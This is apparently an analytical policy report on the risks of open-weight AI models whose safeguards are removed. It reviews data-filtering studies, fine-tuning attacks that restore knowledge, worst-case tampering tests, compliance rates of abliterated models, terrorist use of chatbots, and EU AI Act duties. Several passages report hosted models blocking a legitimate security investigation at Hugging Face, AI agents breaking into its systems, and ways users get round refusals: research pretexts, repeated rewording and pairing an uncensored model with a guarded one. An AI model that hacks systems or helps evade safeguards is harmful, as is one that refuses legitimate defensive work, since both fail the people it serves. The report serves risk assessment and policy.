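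The researchers applied only the word search to the main pretraining data and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. They preferred losing harmless biology to missing something dangerous. They used the second stage for one model's final phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions that require similar expertise to hazardous ones but whose answers are not hazardous. The existing test was flawed because always choosing the longest of its four answers gave a score of 46%, when random guessing should give 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did about as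 well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

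The researchers had less success with false information. They rewrote scientific documents to contain errors and mixed them into the training data, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. The altered documents added no convincing protection and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology in a way that helped them guess.

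The main result is strong evidence, but only about small models and one kind of knowledge. All the models were weaker than other open models of their size, none had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with a real project. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might have worked better than theirs.

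It's also unclear how filtering would work for larger models. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, ask whether models that learn more from each document need stricter filtering, and whether a capable model could infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A filter for a leading model would also have to work in many languages.

### The cost of putting knowledge back

The researchers' own ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues say that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

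O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be the real obstacle for an attacker. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents. That collection and related tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. However, nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

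In the formula for the cost per user, filtering raises *F*, the one-off cost of making a harmful version. If *F* rose to $200,000 and 3,700 people split it, each would pay about $54, which is a thousand times the share for a $200 removal but still affordable. Filtering would therefore protect best against people working alone. Its protection against everyone else depends on whether anyone with the expertise would publish a model with the knowledge restored, and few biologists have an obvious reason to do so.

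### Knowledge supplied at the moment of use

A person can also paste a scientific paper into a conversation with a filtered model, or connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when they were shown the relevant summary.

To add another defence, the researchers combined filtering with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models given both treatments resisted answering even when the prompt included text containing the answer. But no version resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that text.

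O'Brien and colleagues also reply that if a model can find a document with a search engine, so can its user, in which case the model adds little. This is persuasive when the document states the answer, but less so when someone has to know which papers to look for, notice that two of them conflict, or adapt a procedure that has failed. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own subject better than beginners do. They add that the same may be true of models, though as far as they know nobody has tested this in large ones.

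The open-book questions were designed to be easy for a non-expert who had the summary, so they mostly measured reading comprehension. A better test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same library and a long, realistic task. If the filtered model did much worse, that would show missing knowledge still hinders an attacker even when the model can look things up.

### Whether a model has to understand harm to refuse it

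Another objection is that a model with no experience of harmful material may fail to recognise a malicious request. In separate experiments, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data, then trained the models to be safe. Some of these models were easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

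O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model needs no rare facts to insult someone or to comply with a request, and can pick up either habit from ordinary text. The details of a laboratory method appear in far fewer documents, so removing those documents can leave a gap in the model's knowledge. Their hypothesis fits their own results and those of Maini and colleagues, whose filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

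Filtering might make a stripped model less useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but it offers little against harassment or encouragement to violence, since these mostly depend on what a model will say. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

Filtering has also failed in at least one commercial model. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. After both models were trained further to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as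 its general ability would predict.

Halving a dataset is very different from trying to remove a subject from it. Suppose a fact appears in ten documents. If a developer has a 50% chance of removing each one, the fact disappears completely less than 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 99%, it disappears about 90% of the time. Models don't learn every fact from a single mention, so the real difference may be smaller, but it could explain much of the contrast between the two studies. OpenAI did not say how much its other filter removed.

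### Knowledge in removable modules

A filtered model is less useful to vaccine researchers and others with good reason to ask about dangerous subjects. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but would have to pay for another training run.

Modular training is meant to avoid this. The company AE Studio (2026) worked with Anthropic to develop GRAM, a method of training a model so that knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology and cyberattacks collects in separate modules. A model's developer can remove these modules before publishing the weights and, in principle, offer the complete model to vetted customers through a closed service.

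AE Studio says that one such model matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every size it tested. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, says that simulated attackers failed to train the missing knowledge back in. Both claims come from a press release that doesn't include the models' sizes or how long the attackers tried. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which helped produce the work, cited it as promising in his July statement on open weights.

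If the results hold for large models, modules would make it cheaper for a developer to leave dangerous knowledge out of a public release. But users could still supply the knowledge themselves, and the developer would still have to decide which subjects belong in a module.

### Testing a weakened version before release

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can still test what a tampered model could do. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made worst-case versions of the larger model, training one to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks.

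The imagined attacker had expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. If even this attacker would gain little, the developer can be more confident that weaker attackers would also gain little.

Testing only the released version would be misleading. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the worst-case version scored higher than human experts. OpenAI reduced refusals of unsafe requests in general to nearly 0% while preserving the model's other abilities.

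In one of two comparisons, Wallace and colleagues then tested the worst-case gpt-oss against o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give beginners meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, but did worse on the other three and in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that the worst-case model did not reach the High level in either field.

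Wallace and colleagues also compared the worst-case gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already public. It was generally the most capable of them in biology. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than a DeepSeek model with web access. But on most of OpenAI's own tests, some existing open model came close to the untampered gpt-oss without web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance it.

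OpenAI did not give the rival models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, and it acknowledges that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. The comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little marginal risk. It also leaves unmeasured how dangerous the existing open models already were.

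A worst-case test can show that a model is dangerous more firmly than it can show that one is safe, because someone may later find a better way to tamper with the model or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. OpenAI's result applies to one model, tested with the methods of August 2025.

Still, this kind of test is more useful than a count of refusals for deciding whether to release a model. It's also expensive in the form OpenAI used. A smaller developer could run TamperBench, which is free, to find out how easily its model's refusals can be removed. TamperBench wouldn't measure how much dangerous help the model could give without them, and the developer would need biologists or security experts to assess that.

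### How much researchers should publish

Outsiders found the weaknesses in TAR because its creators had released their code and models. They can test *Deep Ignorance* in the same way, since O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code, though not the documents the filter removed. OpenAI described its malicious training only in general terms and did not release the resulting models.

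Base Labs, which has a 2026 safety project with Hugging Face and the AI research company Goodfire, favours openness on principle. According to its *A note from the lab*, much of the science of training is kept inside leading laboratories, and Base Labs intends to publish its own work "without exception". Publishing everything would make its safeguards easier for outsiders to check. In research on filtering, however, the promise, taken literally, would also cover the documents removed from the training data. Those could give an attacker the data that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be hardest to obtain.

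## Whether models without safeguards add to harm

Developers can't yet stop a determined person from removing a model's safeguards, so it matters how much harm those safeguards were preventing. A model without them can answer a dangerous question wrongly or repeat what a search engine would have found, and few of the people who get a dangerous answer will act on it. Public debate often overlooks this and treats the answer itself as the harm. Researchers have shown clearly that models without safeguards answer dangerous questions, but they know less about whether the answers help, and hardly anything about how many crimes have depended on them.

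### How often stripped models answer

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models a set of unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or criminal instructions. On average they complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, the figure for modified models in his preprint a month earlier.) Larger models did not reliably comply more often, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion.

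Lin and colleagues found that the abliterated models they tested answered 68.0% of harmful requests, compared with 12.5% for the originals. Further training had a similar effect, raising the rate from 20.6% to 77.6%. The researchers also had two AI models score how harmful the answers were. Abliteration raised the average score from about 1.5, which is close to that of a plain refusal, to more than 4.3, so the stripped models were doing more than agreeing and then writing something empty. However, an AI model can rate a text as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

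Tech Against Terrorism, Adam Hadley's organisation, ran the only one of these tests that focuses on terrorism. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 27 leading models and almost 2,500 prompts. Two of the models were versions that anyone could download with the safeguards already removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. The organisation calls the results a conservative floor because a real user would try again after a refusal. That is fair for most of the models, but the two stripped of safeguards almost never refused. Trying again would therefore mainly raise the figures for models that still have safeguards, which would narrow the gap between the two groups.

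### Safeguards that already leak

In the same pilot, compliance rose from 17% when the prompt stated a harmful purpose to 42% when it gave research as the reason, although the technical content of the request was the same. A criminal can lie to an ordinary model about their purpose, so 42% is a better baseline than 17% for judging how much a stripped model adds.

Both percentages appear to be averages over all 27 models, including the two stripped ones. If every model received the same number of prompts, and the stripped pair answered 95% of them regardless of the stated purpose, the other 25 models complied with about 11% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 38% of those that claimed to be research. On these assumptions, falsely claiming a research purpose closes about a third of the gap in compliance between an ordinary model and a stripped one.

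Repeated attempts would take them further. If a model answers a share *c* of requests, and each new wording has an independent chance of success, then the probability of getting at least one answer in *k* attempts is

**1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>**

| Attempts | Ordinary model, harmful purpose stated (*c* = 11%) | Ordinary model, research pretext (*c* = 38%) | Stripped model (*c* = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
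| 1 | 11% | 38% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 91% | Over 99% |

The figures in the middle columns are too high for many requests, because a model that refuses one wording is likely to refuse the next, and a hosted service can close the account of someone who keeps asking. Even so, much of the advantage of a model without safeguards is that its user avoids the failed attempts and the risk of being noticed while making them.

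How much a model without safeguards helps a user depends on the subject. The models in the pilot refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Hadley says the models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Removing the safeguards should therefore make a large difference to answers about explosives and a much smaller one to answers about avoiding detection.

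A count of refusals can also make an ordinary model look safer than it is. In the pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals, but in another 15% the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.

### Whether the answers beat a web search

Tech Against Terrorism graded each answer on how far it went beyond what a competent person could have found online in a comparable time. It established that baseline by having software run web searches equivalent to each prompt. About a third of responses gave usable help by this standard. If none of the full refusals did, about three-quarters of the remaining responses must have.

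Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on, according to Hadley. Only two of the 27 were stripped, so at least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine still had their safeguards. This is worrying for the industry, but it weakens the case that stripped models are the main source of the danger. The organisation's summary gives the stripped pair's compliance rates but not the share of their answers that went beyond what a web search would find, which would better show what the stripping added.

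Comparing models with search is better than counting refusals, but the comparison gives the person searching only about as much time as the model's user, and someone planning an attack may have months. Hadley concedes in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that a determined person will eventually find most information. He thinks models change how quickly and easily people find it, and that a chatbot can act as a coach, which a manual cannot. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but doubts that AI will make them more successful.

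The pilot can't show whether a coach of this kind would help a beginner succeed, because nobody in it tried to carry out the instructions. A trial in a real laboratory gives better evidence.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, including search engines and YouTube, while the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers who judged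 the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed in the internet group, which had no AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI were 6.6%, that interval would put the rate with AI between about 2% and 17%.

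Other measures favoured the group with AI. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, against 55.3% for the other group, and its members finished that task about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant in the full sample, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

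After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. The researchers consider a benefit of more than 2.6 times unlikely.

Records of what people did suggest that the help was limited because the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

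The companies' separate classifiers were off in this study, but the researchers do not report removing the models' trained refusals, and they did not compare stripped models with models that had safeguards. The result is still informative about stripped models because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work, which the models had little reason to refuse. If a willing model gives a beginner only modest help beyond the internet, removing another model's refusals cannot add much more than that, unless the other model is more capable.

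The trial probably also overstates how easily a beginner could do the whole job. Participants had a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, while a criminal would have to obtain both. The researchers also tested the stages separately and simplified some of them. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models improve, specialised biology tools now exist, and people get better at using AI. The result is also weak evidence about fraud or harassment, where the text itself causes most of the harm and people need no laboratory skill.

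### How capable a stripped model can be

The trial's models were among the best of mid-2025, and none of the main ones was open-weight. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones, as WXXI News reports, the best downloadable models by the summer of 2026 were about as good as those in the trial. The trial's results may therefore describe current open-weight models better than current closed ones.

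The lag varies by subject. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, on a cyberattack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards were still in place and did not stop it from trying to develop code that exploits security flaws. Removing a model's safeguards adds little on a subject where the model wasn't refusing requests.

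Few people could run a model as large as Kimi K3, and the models most often stripped of safeguards are far smaller and weaker. A tester who asks whether the best open-weight model could help with an attack is therefore testing a more capable model than most people can run at home.

Open models' one-year lag behind closed models helps defenders only if they use the time. Security researchers told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that companies using closed models to find and repair flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. Once the flaws are repaired, an open model that can find them a year later is much less dangerous. There is no comparable repair for a dangerous biological method, so the same delay may only postpone the problem.

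An attacker can also combine models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes an experiment in which a team used an uncensored model to write basic ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and then improved it with a more capable model that still had safeguards. The team needed the uncensored model only for the part that the more capable one would have refused. When a task can be divided this way, comparing what each model can do alone will understate what a person can do with both.

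### What people build with stripped models

10a Labs again used an AI model, without human checks, to sort the 1,643 applications it found on GitHub by apparent purpose. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classes 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 1,232 are "ambiguous". The model evidently classed none as harmless, although 16% of the applications process documents.

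Lin and colleagues used human reviewers and got a very different result. Two security professionals examined GitHub projects for a week and agreed that 229 of them ran on uncensored models. They judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories, and found that most of the projects were private chat services with benign purposes.

If 6% were the right share for 10a Labs' collection, it would contain about 100 malicious applications instead of 411. The real share may have risen between the two studies, which also searched for different model names. Differences in how they defined a malicious application probably explain more of the gap. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools, and a program that attacks computers to test their defences looks the same as one that attacks them for profit. The nine programs it identified as dedicated malware generators are less open to interpretation.

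Commercial websites showed more signs of harmful purposes. Of the 52 that Lin and colleagues linked to uncensored open-weight models, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, ten help with hacking or malicious code, and eight sexual stories. Some offered several of these. The researchers classed 43 of the sites as providing malicious services, but that total depends on treating sexual role-play as malicious, although much of it is fiction for adults and lawful in many countries. The ten hacking sites are better evidence of a criminal market, though some of their customers may be security defenders.

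One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users is a clearer case of harm. Its operator had renamed two uncensored models, apparently to hide their origin. Other researchers had reported that the service contained scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The operator banned such scenarios and began deleting them, but some users disguised theirs to evade the ban. The service also offered leading commercial models on its more expensive plans, so the abuse can't be traced to the uncensored models without knowing which model each user chose.

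On the three underground forums that Lin and colleagues searched, 20 of the 32 relevant listings advertised applications, and most of the rest gave instructions for building one. People advertised models stripped of their safeguards for malicious code, hacking and sexual role-play. The advertisements show that people tried to sell these models, but finding out whether buyers then defrauded or hacked anyone, and whether an ordinary chatbot would have served them as well, would take evidence from victims and investigators.

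### Attacks and the models behind them

Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly known attacks and plots in which the people involved got practical help from AI. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A death counts as linked if someone involved used AI, whether or not the victim would have died anyway.

Tech Against Terrorism does not say in its summary how many of the cases involved a model with its safeguards removed. Several attacks and alleged plots reported elsewhere give some indication. In one alleged plot, French investigators said a man had used ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1625*). He denied planning an attack and said he had been curious.

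The fullest account of an armed group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They told her both main factions used AI to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and review what had gone wrong, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

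The Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a case that may have involved a stripped model. A user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. The claim could be a boast, and the "uncensored AI" could be a service that relies on an ordinary commercial model.

| Case | AI named | Reported use | Source |
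|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Palisades fire, California, 2025 | ChatGPT | An arson suspect made images of burning cities and asked about legal responsibility for a fire | DW |
| School stabbing, Finland, May 2025 | ChatGPT | The attacker, aged 16, had help with a manifesto | DW |
| School shooting, British Columbia, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Violent activity that the province says OpenAI should have reported | DW |
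| Alleged Paris plot | ChatGPT | Alleged research on explosives | AI Incident Database |
| Boko Haram factions | Six mainstream chatbots | Weapons, tactics and reviews of attacks | HSToday |
| Pro-ISIS chat room | An unnamed "uncensored AI" | Claimed research on explosives | Counter Extremism Project |

In these six cases, the only evidence that anyone used a stripped model is an unverified claim by someone who is not reported to have attacked anyone. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the tracker's 70 deaths to stripped models.

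Some of the people in the table apparently did not need a model without safeguards. A model with its safeguards intact will help write a manifesto if the user leaves out the violent parts, and will draw a burning city for a novelist. Boko Haram's factions met refusals but found ways around them. Outside contacts linked to Islamic State trained selected members, provided laptops and helped when a chatbot would not answer. Members switched accounts when a company blocked one or when an account became risky to use.

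A stripped model would have spared them that work, but any model small enough to run in a camp would have given weaker answers. An organisation with trainers and several paid subscriptions probably gains less from a stripped model than a teenager who gives up after two refusals. This fits the access view's concern with casual users, but it is an inference from how the two kinds of user behave. No study has compared how far each gets with and without a stripped model.

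Several researchers doubt that AI has changed terrorism much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that it makes propaganda and research more efficient without giving terrorists fundamentally new capabilities. They say terrorists prefer cheap, reliable technology, such as a Swiss parking timer that the Provisional IRA used in bombs in the 1970s. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons but never showed a serious ability to use them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that the effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, and that terrorists will rely on commercial models and open-source tools. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise a tendency to portray violent extremists as quick and skilled at adopting technology.

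Juelich's interviews, which came out after Glazzard and colleagues published, weaken the claim that terrorists have made little practical use of AI. Glazzard and colleagues also say that low internet access in places such as Chad limits AI's spread. The Boko Haram factions got around this by having a few specialists question the models for everyone.

But Juelich does not claim that AI made possible any attack that would not otherwise have happened, and she did not measure how much it improved the group's abilities. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but they were relying on memory, and the group was also receiving other training from the same foreign networks. Her evidence that the group adopted AI is strong. Her evidence about AI's effect on the group's abilities is much weaker, so the sceptics could still be right about that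 effect.

### Why private use is hard to count

Few known cases involve stripped models, partly because of how cases come to light. Companies that run chatbots keep records that police can request. According to DW, one expert told a UK parliamentary inquiry that court filings and forensic reports increasingly include chat logs. A model running on the user's own laptop sends no records to a company. Police may find the model and its saved conversations if they seize the laptop, but they first have to identify a suspect, and the user may have deleted everything. Security agencies also rarely disclose how an attacker used AI.

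The size of this bias can be estimated roughly. Let *s* be the true share of AI-assisted cases that involve a stripped model. Let *l* be the chance that such a case becomes public with the tool identified, and *h* the same chance for a case involving a hosted chatbot. The share of stripped models among public cases is then

***sl* / (*sl* + (1 − *s*)*h*)**

The table applies this to 30 public cases, assuming that one in five of all cases really involves a stripped model.

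| How likely a stripped-model case is to become public | Share among public cases | Expected number in 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| As likely as a hosted case | 20% | 6 |
| One-fifth as likely | 5% | 1.4 |
| One-twentieth as likely | 1% | 0.4 |

In the middle row, there is still a 23% chance that a tracker of 30 cases would contain no stripped model. The absence of such cases is therefore compatible with either a fair amount of hidden use or almost none. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence on how often police find local models.

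Timing adds to the difficulty because Heretic appeared only in late 2025, and Hadley notes that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. Courts would have heard few cases by now even if the tool had led many more people to misuse stripped models.

Fraud is harder still to attribute. A victim who receives a persuasive email can't tell whether it was written by a model with its safeguards removed, an ordinary chatbot or a person. All three may cause the same losses, so a rise in fraud losses would not show which of them caused it. Investigators would need the sender's computer or a cooperative witness to find out.

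Outsiders can see some of this use. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for access to hosted models. Private hosting of uncensored models had evidently not caught on there, though start-ups have since begun to sell access to them. Researchers can also scan for servers that their owners have left open to the internet and see which models those servers offer. Such scans would find careless operators more readily than careful ones. They would show what a model is available for, but not what people did with its answers.

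Police forces would help most by recording and regularly disclosing whether a seized device held a language model, whether anyone had removed its safeguards and what the suspect had asked it. Researchers could then begin to estimate *l*, even from a few hundred devices. To assess marginal risk, they would still have to ask what the suspect could have obtained from an ordinary chatbot.

### Defensive uses and the Hugging Face breach

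The comparison should also include the lawful work people do with models that don't refuse requests. Much of this work seems mundane, judging by the document-processing tools in 10a Labs' collection and the private chat services that Lin and colleagues reviewed. For example, a person summarising court records about a violent crime may just want a program that doesn't stop halfway. The most important examples are in cybersecurity, where refusals can delay people responding to an attack.

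In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into parts of its systems. Its security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The providers blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an intruder. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

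This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted services can obstruct legitimate defence when speed matters. It is also good evidence for open weights, because running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which no hosted service could have offered on the same terms.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 does not show that defenders need models without safeguards. Nobody reported that Hugging Face had removed the model's safeguards, and the ordinary version was apparently enough. Hackers had found GLM-5.2's limits easy to get around, so it may be unusually permissive. A defender using an open-weight model that refuses more often might have had to remove its safeguards or find another model.

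The attack itself also does not count as harm from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Hugging Face said at first that it did not know whether the attacker had used a manipulated hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the agents turned out to be OpenAI's.

The Decoder points out that Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. The company advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted services. Providers could deal with part of the problem by giving verified security teams access to versions with fewer restrictions. That would have let Hugging Face's investigators put their questions to a more capable model, but they would still have had to send the attacker's data and the stolen credentials to another company.

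## Which laws reach developers, hosts and people who modify models

A legal duty reduces misuse only if an authority can find the person who owes it. Developers and hubs are easier to find than pseudonymous editors or people who run models at home. The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, places most of its duties for published weights on the developer.

### Developers who publish weights

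The AI Act's duties apply to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. That is typical for a model with a billion parameters, so the rules cover most models that people run on laptops. Offering a download counts as putting a model on the market, and the duties also apply to companies outside the EU.

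A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Open-source developers don't have to provide either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the rule, requires their licence to let people use, modify and distribute the model, and requires them to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They also can't make money from access. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, they lose the exemption if they charge commercial users under a second licence, or if they collect users' personal data for anything other than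 strictly security purposes.

None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. A developer could publish an ordinary open-weight model with no safety training and still meet all of them. The exemption also means that a foreign open-source developer may have no representative in the EU for the Commission to contact.

The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", and those models get no open-source exemption. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can designate other models that are as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though the provider may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. It must also test the model by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. To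 assess the risk of an open release, a developer would probably have to remove the model's refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A rule of thumb shows which models the presumption covers:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and only that part counts. The table assumes that every model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

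| Size of the model | Parameters used for each token | Operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 1 trillion (the design of Kimi K2) | 32 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 400 billion | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

These figures are rough, and later rounds of training would raise them. But they suggest that the presumption leaves out most of the models that people strip at home, and possibly some that need a data centre. To cover a trillion-parameter model below the threshold, the Commission would have to use its power to designate it.

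Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate models and demand information. Businesses that build on a model can report its provider through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

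The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so this power is most useful in the first hours after release, when the Commission is unlikely to have finished an evaluation. Fines should work well against a company that sells other products in Europe, but a foreign developer with no European business could ignore them, and Europeans could still download its model from a hub.

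The United States has relied on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also ordered classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities, which the agencies will use to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can decline a review without breaking any rule, so the order is most useful with companies that already cooperate. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism objects that the government's agreements with leading laboratories cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, but nobody seems to be planning similar tests of how models respond to terrorists. NCITE's April demonstration to House members also imposed no duties.

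### People who edit models

Under the Commission's test, someone who changes a model can also become a provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of training tokens, so someone editing the same model would have to train it on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

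For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, that is 5 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models used about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/17,000 of that amount, and removing refusals takes far fewer. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, an editor who can't estimate how much computing went into the original model can use a fixed threshold instead. For models without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 700 billion tokens of extra training for an 8-billion-parameter model. Running Heretic on a home computer takes far less computing than either threshold.

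Freshfields, a law firm, says the Commission is looking for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and treats the amount of computing used to modify the model as a sign of one. This is sensible for most changes, since a hospital that tunes a model on its own records shouldn't have the same obligations as Meta. But removing a model's refusals may change its risk a great deal while using almost no computing, so the amount of computing is a poor sign of risk in this case.

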